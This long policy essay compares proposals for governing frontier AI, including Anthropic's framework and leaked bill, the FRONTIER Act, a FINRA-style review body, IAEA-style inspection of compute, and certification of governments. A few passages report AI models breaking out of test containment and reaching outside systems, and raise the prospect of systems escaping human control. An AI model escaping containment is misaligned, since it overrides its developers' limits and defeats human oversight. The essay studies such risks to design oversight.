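The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their own models for the four risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. A government agency could eventually take over the evaluator's work.

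The comparison with aviation is loose. An aircraft stays on the ground until the FAA approves it, whereas a developer under this framework could release a model unless the agency found a violation. Violations would include missing reports, an evaluator with a conflict of interest or too little access, and a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

Anthropic left open how much power the agency should have. In the strongest version, it could fine developers, forbid further releases and restrict models already in use. In a weaker version, it would have to ask a court to order these measures, and it could rely only on the listed violations, not its own view of the risk. The weaker version would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked, but it would also make the agency depend on the evaluator, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's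 employees.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft was weaker than those proposals in several places.

| | June framework | Leaked draft |
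|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe in any of the four areas, or a failure of reporting or evaluation | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Who can block it | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
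| Evaluators | Standards, and possibly licences and random assignment | Registration, with evaluators certifying themselves |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a regime at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes how hard it would be to stop a model under the draft bill. A court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

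The draft would also have kept states from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might protect the public less than existing law does. His concern is practical because eight states suing OpenAI want a court to halt the company's testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

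Some parts were stronger than the framework. A court could halt a company's internal use of a model, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems. The developer would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, but the attack did far less damage than was needed to block a model.

One argument for limiting the government's power is that a hostile president could abuse it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, is quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) as saying that rules on emergency shutdowns are among the easiest to abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and restricted its newest models in June. Bullock found Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER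 Act but "pretty reasonable".

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company would also reconsider the damage thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from choosing evaluators for their leniency.

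### FINRA and Hassabis's plan

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, watches the markets for manipulation and licenses brokers. Its members fund it through fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It can fine, suspend or expel a member. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on its board.

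These arrangements did not stop Allen Stanford, a Texas financier who defrauded investors of about $7 billion. He sold them certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, partly through an American brokerage firm that FINRA and its predecessor supervised. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The staff failed to investigate properly, partly because they doubted that certificates from a foreign bank counted as securities. An AI body that reviews models before release could similarly fail to investigate accidents during internal testing because they happen before a company submits anything for review.

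In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body modeled on FINRA to review frontier AI models, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and review would become compulsory later. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Amodei instead wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it opens.

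Starting with volunteers has advantages. The body would not have to wait for Congress, it could pay engineers more than a government agency can, and it could change its tests whenever models changed. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft both welcomed the idea.

FINRA's structure would be hard to copy, however. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them could threaten its budget by leaving. A frontier AI body might have six members, and if one left, it could lose a large part of its income and its information about frontier development. Expelling a company would also not stop it from doing business until Congress made membership a requirement. The body would then lose its main advantage over an agency, which is that it does not need a new law.

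In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, the same companies signed the White House accord, but none of the accord's deadlines reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) is for a shared testing body.

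### From regulatory markets to the FRONTIER Act

The idea of licensed private verifiers comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In 2023 they proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways to meet them. A developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, traces the bill's approach to this proposal.

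Supporters prefer private verifiers to a government laboratory because nobody yet knows how to test for many of the dangers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill, makes this argument against simply giving CAISI more money. The advocacy group Fathom expects competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite rules. But the verifiers' customers are the developers, and Bullock expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits, so he considers licensing the bare minimum. Anthropic's leaked draft left out licensing, although Clark had helped to develop the idea.

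Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It sorts companies into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the lower tiers' requirements.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
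| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Follow a published safety framework; pass an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing a developer. Once hired, a verifier could see unredacted records at any time, including those on internal use, and would report to the developer and the department at least every six months.

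Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier loses its licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. It can keep the licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find. They would face few other penalties, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct.

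In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court. Mowshowitz wants this sequence, in which the government stops the model first and argues afterwards. Acting first matters because a dangerous model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it. The time limits also address Anthropic's fear of abuse better than the leaked draft's critics sometimes allow, since a bad order would end within weeks.

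The bill has weaknesses of its own:

- A model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who simply compared the two could approve a model worth $500 billion to the economy despite a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $100 billion.
- The department can raise the computation threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could increasingly fall below the line as algorithms improve.
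- A developer has to answer a verifier's recommendations, but the bill itself does not oblige it to carry them out. Regulations could add that duty later.

NetChoice, which represents technology companies, raised a different objection to a June draft of the bill, telling the Washington Examiner that the audits could expose trade secrets (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). After its introduction, the bill went to House committees. According to sources in Gold's (2026) *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing.

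### One model, three designs

Suppose a very large developer has finished a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a test, people with no training in biology use it to plan most of the steps for making a dangerous virus, and testers get past its refusals within a day. The developer thinks it can fix the refusals and wants to release the model in two weeks.

If AI regulation copied aviation certification exactly, the company could not release the model until the agency agreed that the repair worked. The company would have to prove that the model was safe enough, and it would bear the cost of any delay.

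Anthropic's framework is less clear about this case. The evaluator would report a significant risk, but the listed violation concerns models "as deployed", and this one has not been released. Amodei plainly intends in his essay for the government to be able to stop the release. Under the leaked draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, and the company could answer that nobody outside it had used the model yet.

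Hassabis's body would have up to 30 days to examine the model. While review was voluntary, the company could shorten it, ignore the result or not take part, but it would risk bad publicity and perhaps an export restriction like the one on Anthropic's models. Once review became compulsory, the body could hold the model back if the law required its approval for release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that considers a catastrophe imminent must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and a provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. If the verifier sees only a serious deficiency, it has a week to report the new finding, the company has a week to reply, and the verifier has another week to judge the reply. The model could have been on sale for a week by the end of this process.

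The word "imminent" therefore matters more than whether the tester is public or private. A failed test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, but it doesn't show that anyone is making one, so the risk may not count as imminent. Congress could remove that doubt by treating the planned release of a model that failed such a test as an imminent risk.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Some critics of the AI proposals fear rules so strict that only the leading companies can afford to follow them, while others fear rules too weak to change anything.

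Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, similarly complained that the leaked draft's lower threshold for frontier systems could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, as *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports.

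The charge of favoring large companies is weak against the FRONTIER Act, whose most expensive duties apply only to companies with at least $5 billion in revenue. It is more plausible against an industry-funded body. If the leading companies wrote its tests, they could choose ones that their own models pass easily, and a 30-day review burdens a small company more than a large one.

The evidence for the opposite charge is better. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The company then circulated a draft weaker than both its own public framework and a bill legislators had already introduced. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan, which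 was published eight days before Amodei's, cannot block a release. It adds that policymakers would have to build much of what the plan depends on.

Companies reply that they know the technology best and that legislators asked for their help. Cimino said that members of Congress wanted to see what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill. The proposals would all burden their sponsors more than the current rules do. Still, expertise and a request from legislators are reasons to read a company's draft, not to start negotiations from it, especially when a stronger one exists.

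Making the tester a government agency would not be enough to prevent capture, since the FAA was an agency and Boeing still did much of its checking. Capture depends heavily on who chooses and pays the testers. Boeing employed them for the 737 MAX, and developers would hire their own evaluators under the White House accord, the leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act. But the FRONTIER Act makes independence a condition of a licence and includes a yearly GAO report on whether verifiers remain independent.

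Anthropic's June framework suggested a more direct remedy, in which an industry fund could pay the evaluators and the government could rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random. Evaluators would then not need to please developers to get work. But random assignment requires a reasonable number of competent evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of them does not exist yet.

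## Could an international agency inspect AI development as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites?

An American testing body could examine American models, but it would have no right to enter a data centre in another country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear plants in most of the world, and since 2023 scientists, politicians and AI executives have called for a similar agency for AI. If a government cooperated, inspectors could probably check a large data centre it had declared, but they would find it much harder to show that there were no undeclared ones. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, have not agreed to inspections of any kind.

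### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and runs checks, called "safeguards", that countries don't divert it to weapons. A country first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors then track the material at each plant much like money in a bank account. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 519 kg, either the measurements are slightly off or a kilogram is missing. For plutonium, the agency's benchmark is 8 kg, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

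At a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium, a 1% measurement error is more than 8 kg, so accounting isn't enough. Inspectors also put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras that record between visits. Swabs from walls and equipment can reveal traces of material the country never declared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds satellite images and public information to the list.

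The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors visit places with no declared nuclear material, such as research sites and uranium mines, often at a day's notice. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies its voluntary status as a central weakness of the system.

The IAEA cannot punish violations itself. Its 35-country Board of Governors can refer them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

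### The bargain, and two failures

Most IAEA inspections follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Members may export nuclear material to these countries only under safeguards.

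Under the NPT, the five recognized nuclear powers do not have to accept inspections, though each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites. This makes the treaty an awkward model for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. An exact copy of the treaty would exempt these two countries and inspect the rest, which have much less computing power. The arms control treaties between the superpowers are a closer match. Under New START, for example, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases from 2011 to 2020.

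Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a complex they had been visiting. The agency had mainly been checking what Iraq chose to declare. Governments agreed on the Additional Protocol largely because of this failure.

The inspectors did better in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared a small amount of plutonium, and within months the agency's samples showed that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006, by which time other governments had had more than 13 years'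 warning.

An Iranian exile group publicly named Iran's main secret nuclear sites in 2002, before IAEA inspectors had visited them, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the IAEA with uncovering the country's secret facilities. Inspectors can confirm a tip like this, but they may not know where to look without one.

### Altman's proposals

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) makes the best-known comparison with nuclear inspections. In it, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee projects above a threshold of ability or computing power. It could inspect their systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how they released models. The founders thought tracking chips and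 electricity might make this practical. Companies would adopt parts of the system voluntarily at first, and individual countries would then make them law. Less capable models would need no licence or audit.

Altman raised the idea again at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and added that the organisation would have to react quickly to events, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. In June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that such an organisation should enable the world to slow frontier development when necessary.

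The more concrete plans that OpenAI published over the following months had weaker powers.

| | Agency (2023) | Forum (July 2026) | Standards (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | An international authority | The United States | The United States, through national testing institutes and industry bodies |
| What it could do | Inspect, audit and restrict | Set standards, assess risks and give access to AI | Write technical standards |
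| Who makes companies comply | The authority | Unclear | Each government, if it wants to |

Altman suggested the forum at the G7 summit in June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane describing it as a space for democratic countries, which could hope for continued access to frontier models. A month earlier, Lehane had said that OpenAI would support a US-led body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). These are very different institutions, since a group of democracies could share models and testing methods but could not reassure its members about China.

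In July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set global AI standards in the Financial Times, naming the IAEA as one of its models. The forum would make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules, which resembles the NPT's exchange of access for compliance more than the IAEA's inspections. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre, which leaves enforcement unresolved.

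OpenAI's September plan focuses on AI that helps develop its own successors. Its proposed standards would cover how to measure automated research, when a human must review it and how to report incidents. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company ruling out licences and compulsory review before release. Two days after OpenAI published the plan, Altman told the UN Security Council that common standards would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Standards would help with verification, but inspectors would still need the right to enter and check.

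At the same meeting, Altman said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. He sounded less willing in private. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which retells a report in The Information, he compared three options at a staff meeting in October: an agency like the IAEA, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop the others. He preferred the agency and rejected the single dominant company, but said OpenAI could not afford to fall behind while everyone waited for an agreement.

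### An agency and a chip agreement

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a much more detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies follow them, and spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency as the NPT supports the IAEA. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant.

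| Phase | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes test new frontier models | Every advanced chip gets an identity number and an entry in a registry |
| 2 | The institutes share information and test together | Each owner becomes responsible for its chips, and auditors make random checks |
| 3 | Governments agree on common standards at AI summits | Chips must have built-in security features |
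| 4 | Monitors compare companies' conduct with the standards, and try remote checks | Members withhold advanced chips from countries outside the agency |
| 5 | Inspectors begin trial visits to data centres | |

One possible security feature would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km from the sender.

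Advanced chips are well suited to control because companies can't rely on a stockpile for long, as new generations quickly make old chips uncompetitive, and because there are very few suppliers. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under comparable export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield estimates that reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry.

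The plan is gradual because the IAEA grew gradually. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its standard agreement on inspections came about 13 years after its founding. Roughly the first two phases of the AI agency have begun, but even these depend on political goodwill. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's testing institute early access to models and lifted the block only in October 2026.

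Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. Such an agency could stop allies from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it would not cover the main international race. He argues that his proposed agreement would still be better for China than the existing export controls, because it would let China get chips in return for verified assurances. China may disagree if its rivals set the conditions.

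### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a narrower international body. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which would eventually become public. The scientists consider voluntary commitments insufficient and want developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

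David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that models breaking out of containment during tests prompted it (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The letter partly supports this explanation, describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*). But LeCun's explanation is hardly an argument against the proposal, because most safety standards are meant to prevent engineering failures.

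This body would be far easier to create than an IAEA for AI. It would not have to count chips or prove that secret projects don't exist, and countries could join it without agreeing on whether AI threatens human survival. Its registry would be less reliable for incidents that harmed nobody outside the company, because the body might never learn of them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" with a wider role, including testing and the release of models. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

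### What inspectors would count

Computation is the nearest thing AI has to kilograms of plutonium. Suppose that a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40% of this capacity because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so each chip does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 97 days in a data centre with 30,000 chips.

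Inspectors could use the same arithmetic to check a data centre's declared computation. In a year, 30,000 chips running at 40% of capacity do about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company declares 1 × 10²⁶ for training and 2.5 × 10²⁶ for serving customers, 0.3 × 10²⁶ is unexplained, which is three times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. If the chips actually ran at 45%, the total would be 4.3 × 10²⁶ and the unexplained part would be 0.8 × 10²⁶. A small error in estimating how heavily the chips were used can therefore greatly change the unexplained amount, as a small measurement error can when inspectors account for plutonium.

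The largest projects are getting easier to spot. Belfield expects that a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. But a model with a given dangerous ability is getting easier to train. If the computation it requires falls tenfold every two years, as the estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest, the example changes quickly:

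| Time | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed to finish in 97 days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 30,000 |
| In two years | 10²⁵ | 3,000 |
| In four years | 10²⁴ | 300 |

An agency could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would have to inspect many more sites, including ordinary businesses and universities. Export controls also work less well against smaller runs. Gomes cites a smuggling network that American authorities broke up in 2025, after it had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, which would need 19 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations but only two months for one of 10²⁵.

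Distributed training also makes counting harder. If a company trains one model in ten data centres with 3,000 chips each, the total computation is the same as at one site with 30,000 chips, but no single site looks large enough to train the model. Inspectors would have to combine records from all ten sites, which might be in several countries.

The same chips can also run finished models for customers, which is called inference. Inspectors who count chips can work out the most computing a data centre could have done, but not how much of it was training. A limit on training also wouldn't cover any ability a model gains from longer inference. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or distributed training would greatly weaken the case for his institutions, because they depend on frontier AI requiring rare and visible machines.

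### What could be shown, and to whom

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared work is what the developer claims and complies with the rules. The second is to check that there is no large-scale undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. In Iraq, the IAEA was much better at the first task than the second.

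The researchers describe six largely independent sources of evidence for uses of thousands of chips over several months:

| Source | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip did | Serious technical and security problems remain |
| Devices on the network between chips | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Needs more research, but could work with existing chips |
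| Sensors such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs more research, but could work with existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with employees | Contradictions in a company's account | Mostly ready, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Signs of secret projects | Already in use, with uncertain results |

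Whether countries trust the evidence is as important as what it shows. If American intelligence finds a secret Chinese project, the finding may convince the United States, but a third country cannot easily check it. Evidence from a monitoring device that the United States and China have both examined could convince both countries. None of the technical methods is reliable enough for this yet, and Baker and colleagues expect them to need substantial research and testing.

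A good method would also reveal as little as possible about the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one for the data that enters and leaves a data centre:

1. The inspectors' equipment records a hash of all the traffic, with the time. A hash is a short code calculated from data, which changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The developer declares what work the data centre did.
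3. If the inspectors ask, the developer demonstrates that this work corresponds to the recorded hashes.

The hashes reveal almost nothing about the model. But the developer would still have to prove the match, and a government might want to limit who can see that proof.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, until such tools are ready, physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. This could make an early agreement possible, but governments would have to give inspectors more access, of the kind that makes espionage easiest.

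An agreement might also have to cover research, because a better algorithm can have the same effect as thousands of extra chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including monitoring high-risk organisations as well as their chips. I expect these limits to be much harder to verify than limits on training, because researchers can work on an algorithm with far less equipment than a frontier training run requires.

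### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Accountants can notice a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place. Belfield replies that training is physical and needs expensive machines, much like enriching uranium. He is right about training, but this only helps until a developer publishes the model's weights or a thief copies them. After that, the agency has no way to count the copies. Safeguards for AI would therefore have to include protection against theft, and they would do little about models that anyone can already download.

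A second objection is that companies build frontier AI, whereas the IAEA deals with states. This seems less serious, because private companies also run nuclear power plants, and governments make them admit inspectors. Belfield expects an agency could concentrate on the five to ten largest AI companies, which is a manageable number.

Fears of espionage have obstructed arms inspections before. The Soviet Union long refused inspections on its territory, and concern for trade secrets helped defeat the verification protocol for biological weapons. The risk is much greater with AI than at nuclear sites, because an inspector could steal a copy of a model's weights, which may be worth billions of dollars. Belfield suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips for tampering with the monitoring equipment, which would not require them to see the model. It is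 uncertain whether a government would trust this arrangement with its most valuable technology, especially while the equipment is still experimental.

Critics also argue that in 1957 governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons, but that they do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield hopes that evidence from tests of new models will resolve this disagreement. Tests may persuade governments that a model helps hackers, but they are less likely to settle whether a future system would escape human control.

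*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it shows which policies will not transfer and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One study she reviews finds that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The study contrasts this with the Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal for international control that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily see a US-led AI forum as a similar attempt.

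*OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the United States was exploring an AI hotline with China. This suggests some shared interest, but a hotline does not require either side to reveal what it is building.

Even a successful inspection would not solve the problem of enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA depends on states' consent and cannot enforce its findings alone, and that an AI agency would have similar limits. Enforcement would be harder for AI because the United States and China can both veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. If one cheated, the other would have to respond on its own, for example by withholding chips or resuming its own development. Inspections would still help by giving each side time to respond. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose limits on AI training under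 a coalition led by the United States and China, and make verification central because the two countries do not trust each other.

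## Could an international body certify governments instead of companies?

Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, because an inspector could steal a model. An international body could avoid this problem by examining governments and leaving companies to national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a body and calls the approach jurisdictional certification. The body would check whether each country has adequate rules for AI and enforces them. Other countries would limit AI trade with countries that fail. Aviation, shipping and banking already work in roughly this way.

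### Aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each government oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft. ICAO cannot punish a government that fails an audit, but other countries can. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO's standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. China and the EU have related rules.

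In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious gaps in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded the country's rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025.

ICAO also helps countries that fall short. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there.

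The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments too, but shipping has a second safeguard. The country that registers a ship, known as its "flag state", must make sure the ship is safe. Some flag states earn fees by registering foreign owners' ships, so they have a reason to be lenient. However, any country the ship visits, known as a "port state", can send its own inspectors aboard and detain the ship if it is dangerous. Port authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic rate flag states by their ships' inspection records and check ships from badly rated states more often, so registering with a lax flag state can lead to delays and expense for the shipowner.

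### How a list can hurt a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) fights money laundering and the financing of terrorism. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 Recommendations, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud*. Officials from other countries periodically assess how well each one follows them. Those with weak controls may go on a "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list".

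The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty, as Trager (2026) recounts in Foreign Affairs. FATF requires members to apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries. It does not require them for grey-listed countries, but banks often become cautious anyway. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face billions of dollars in fines and lose the relationships it needs to process dollar payments, so it is often easier to avoid the country altogether.

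Researchers disagree about how much this costs:

- In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.
- In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined records of international bank payments. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before.
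- In 2017, Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general effect of FATF's listings on international bank flows.

These studies cover different years and measure different things. It's also hard to separate the effect of a listing from the effects of other economic trouble. The United Arab Emirates attracted record foreign investment while it was on the grey list from 2022 to 2024, so a listing may have little effect on a rich country with plenty to offer investors.

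Listing seems to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than others did. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. They add that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result.

### The 2023 proposal

Trager and his co-authors' International AI Organization (IAIO) would write standards with national regulators, then certify countries that adopt them in law and can enforce them. It would not cover military or intelligence systems, because arms control tends to be slow and the group did not want to hold up civilian rules. One possible set of standards would require governments to license three things:

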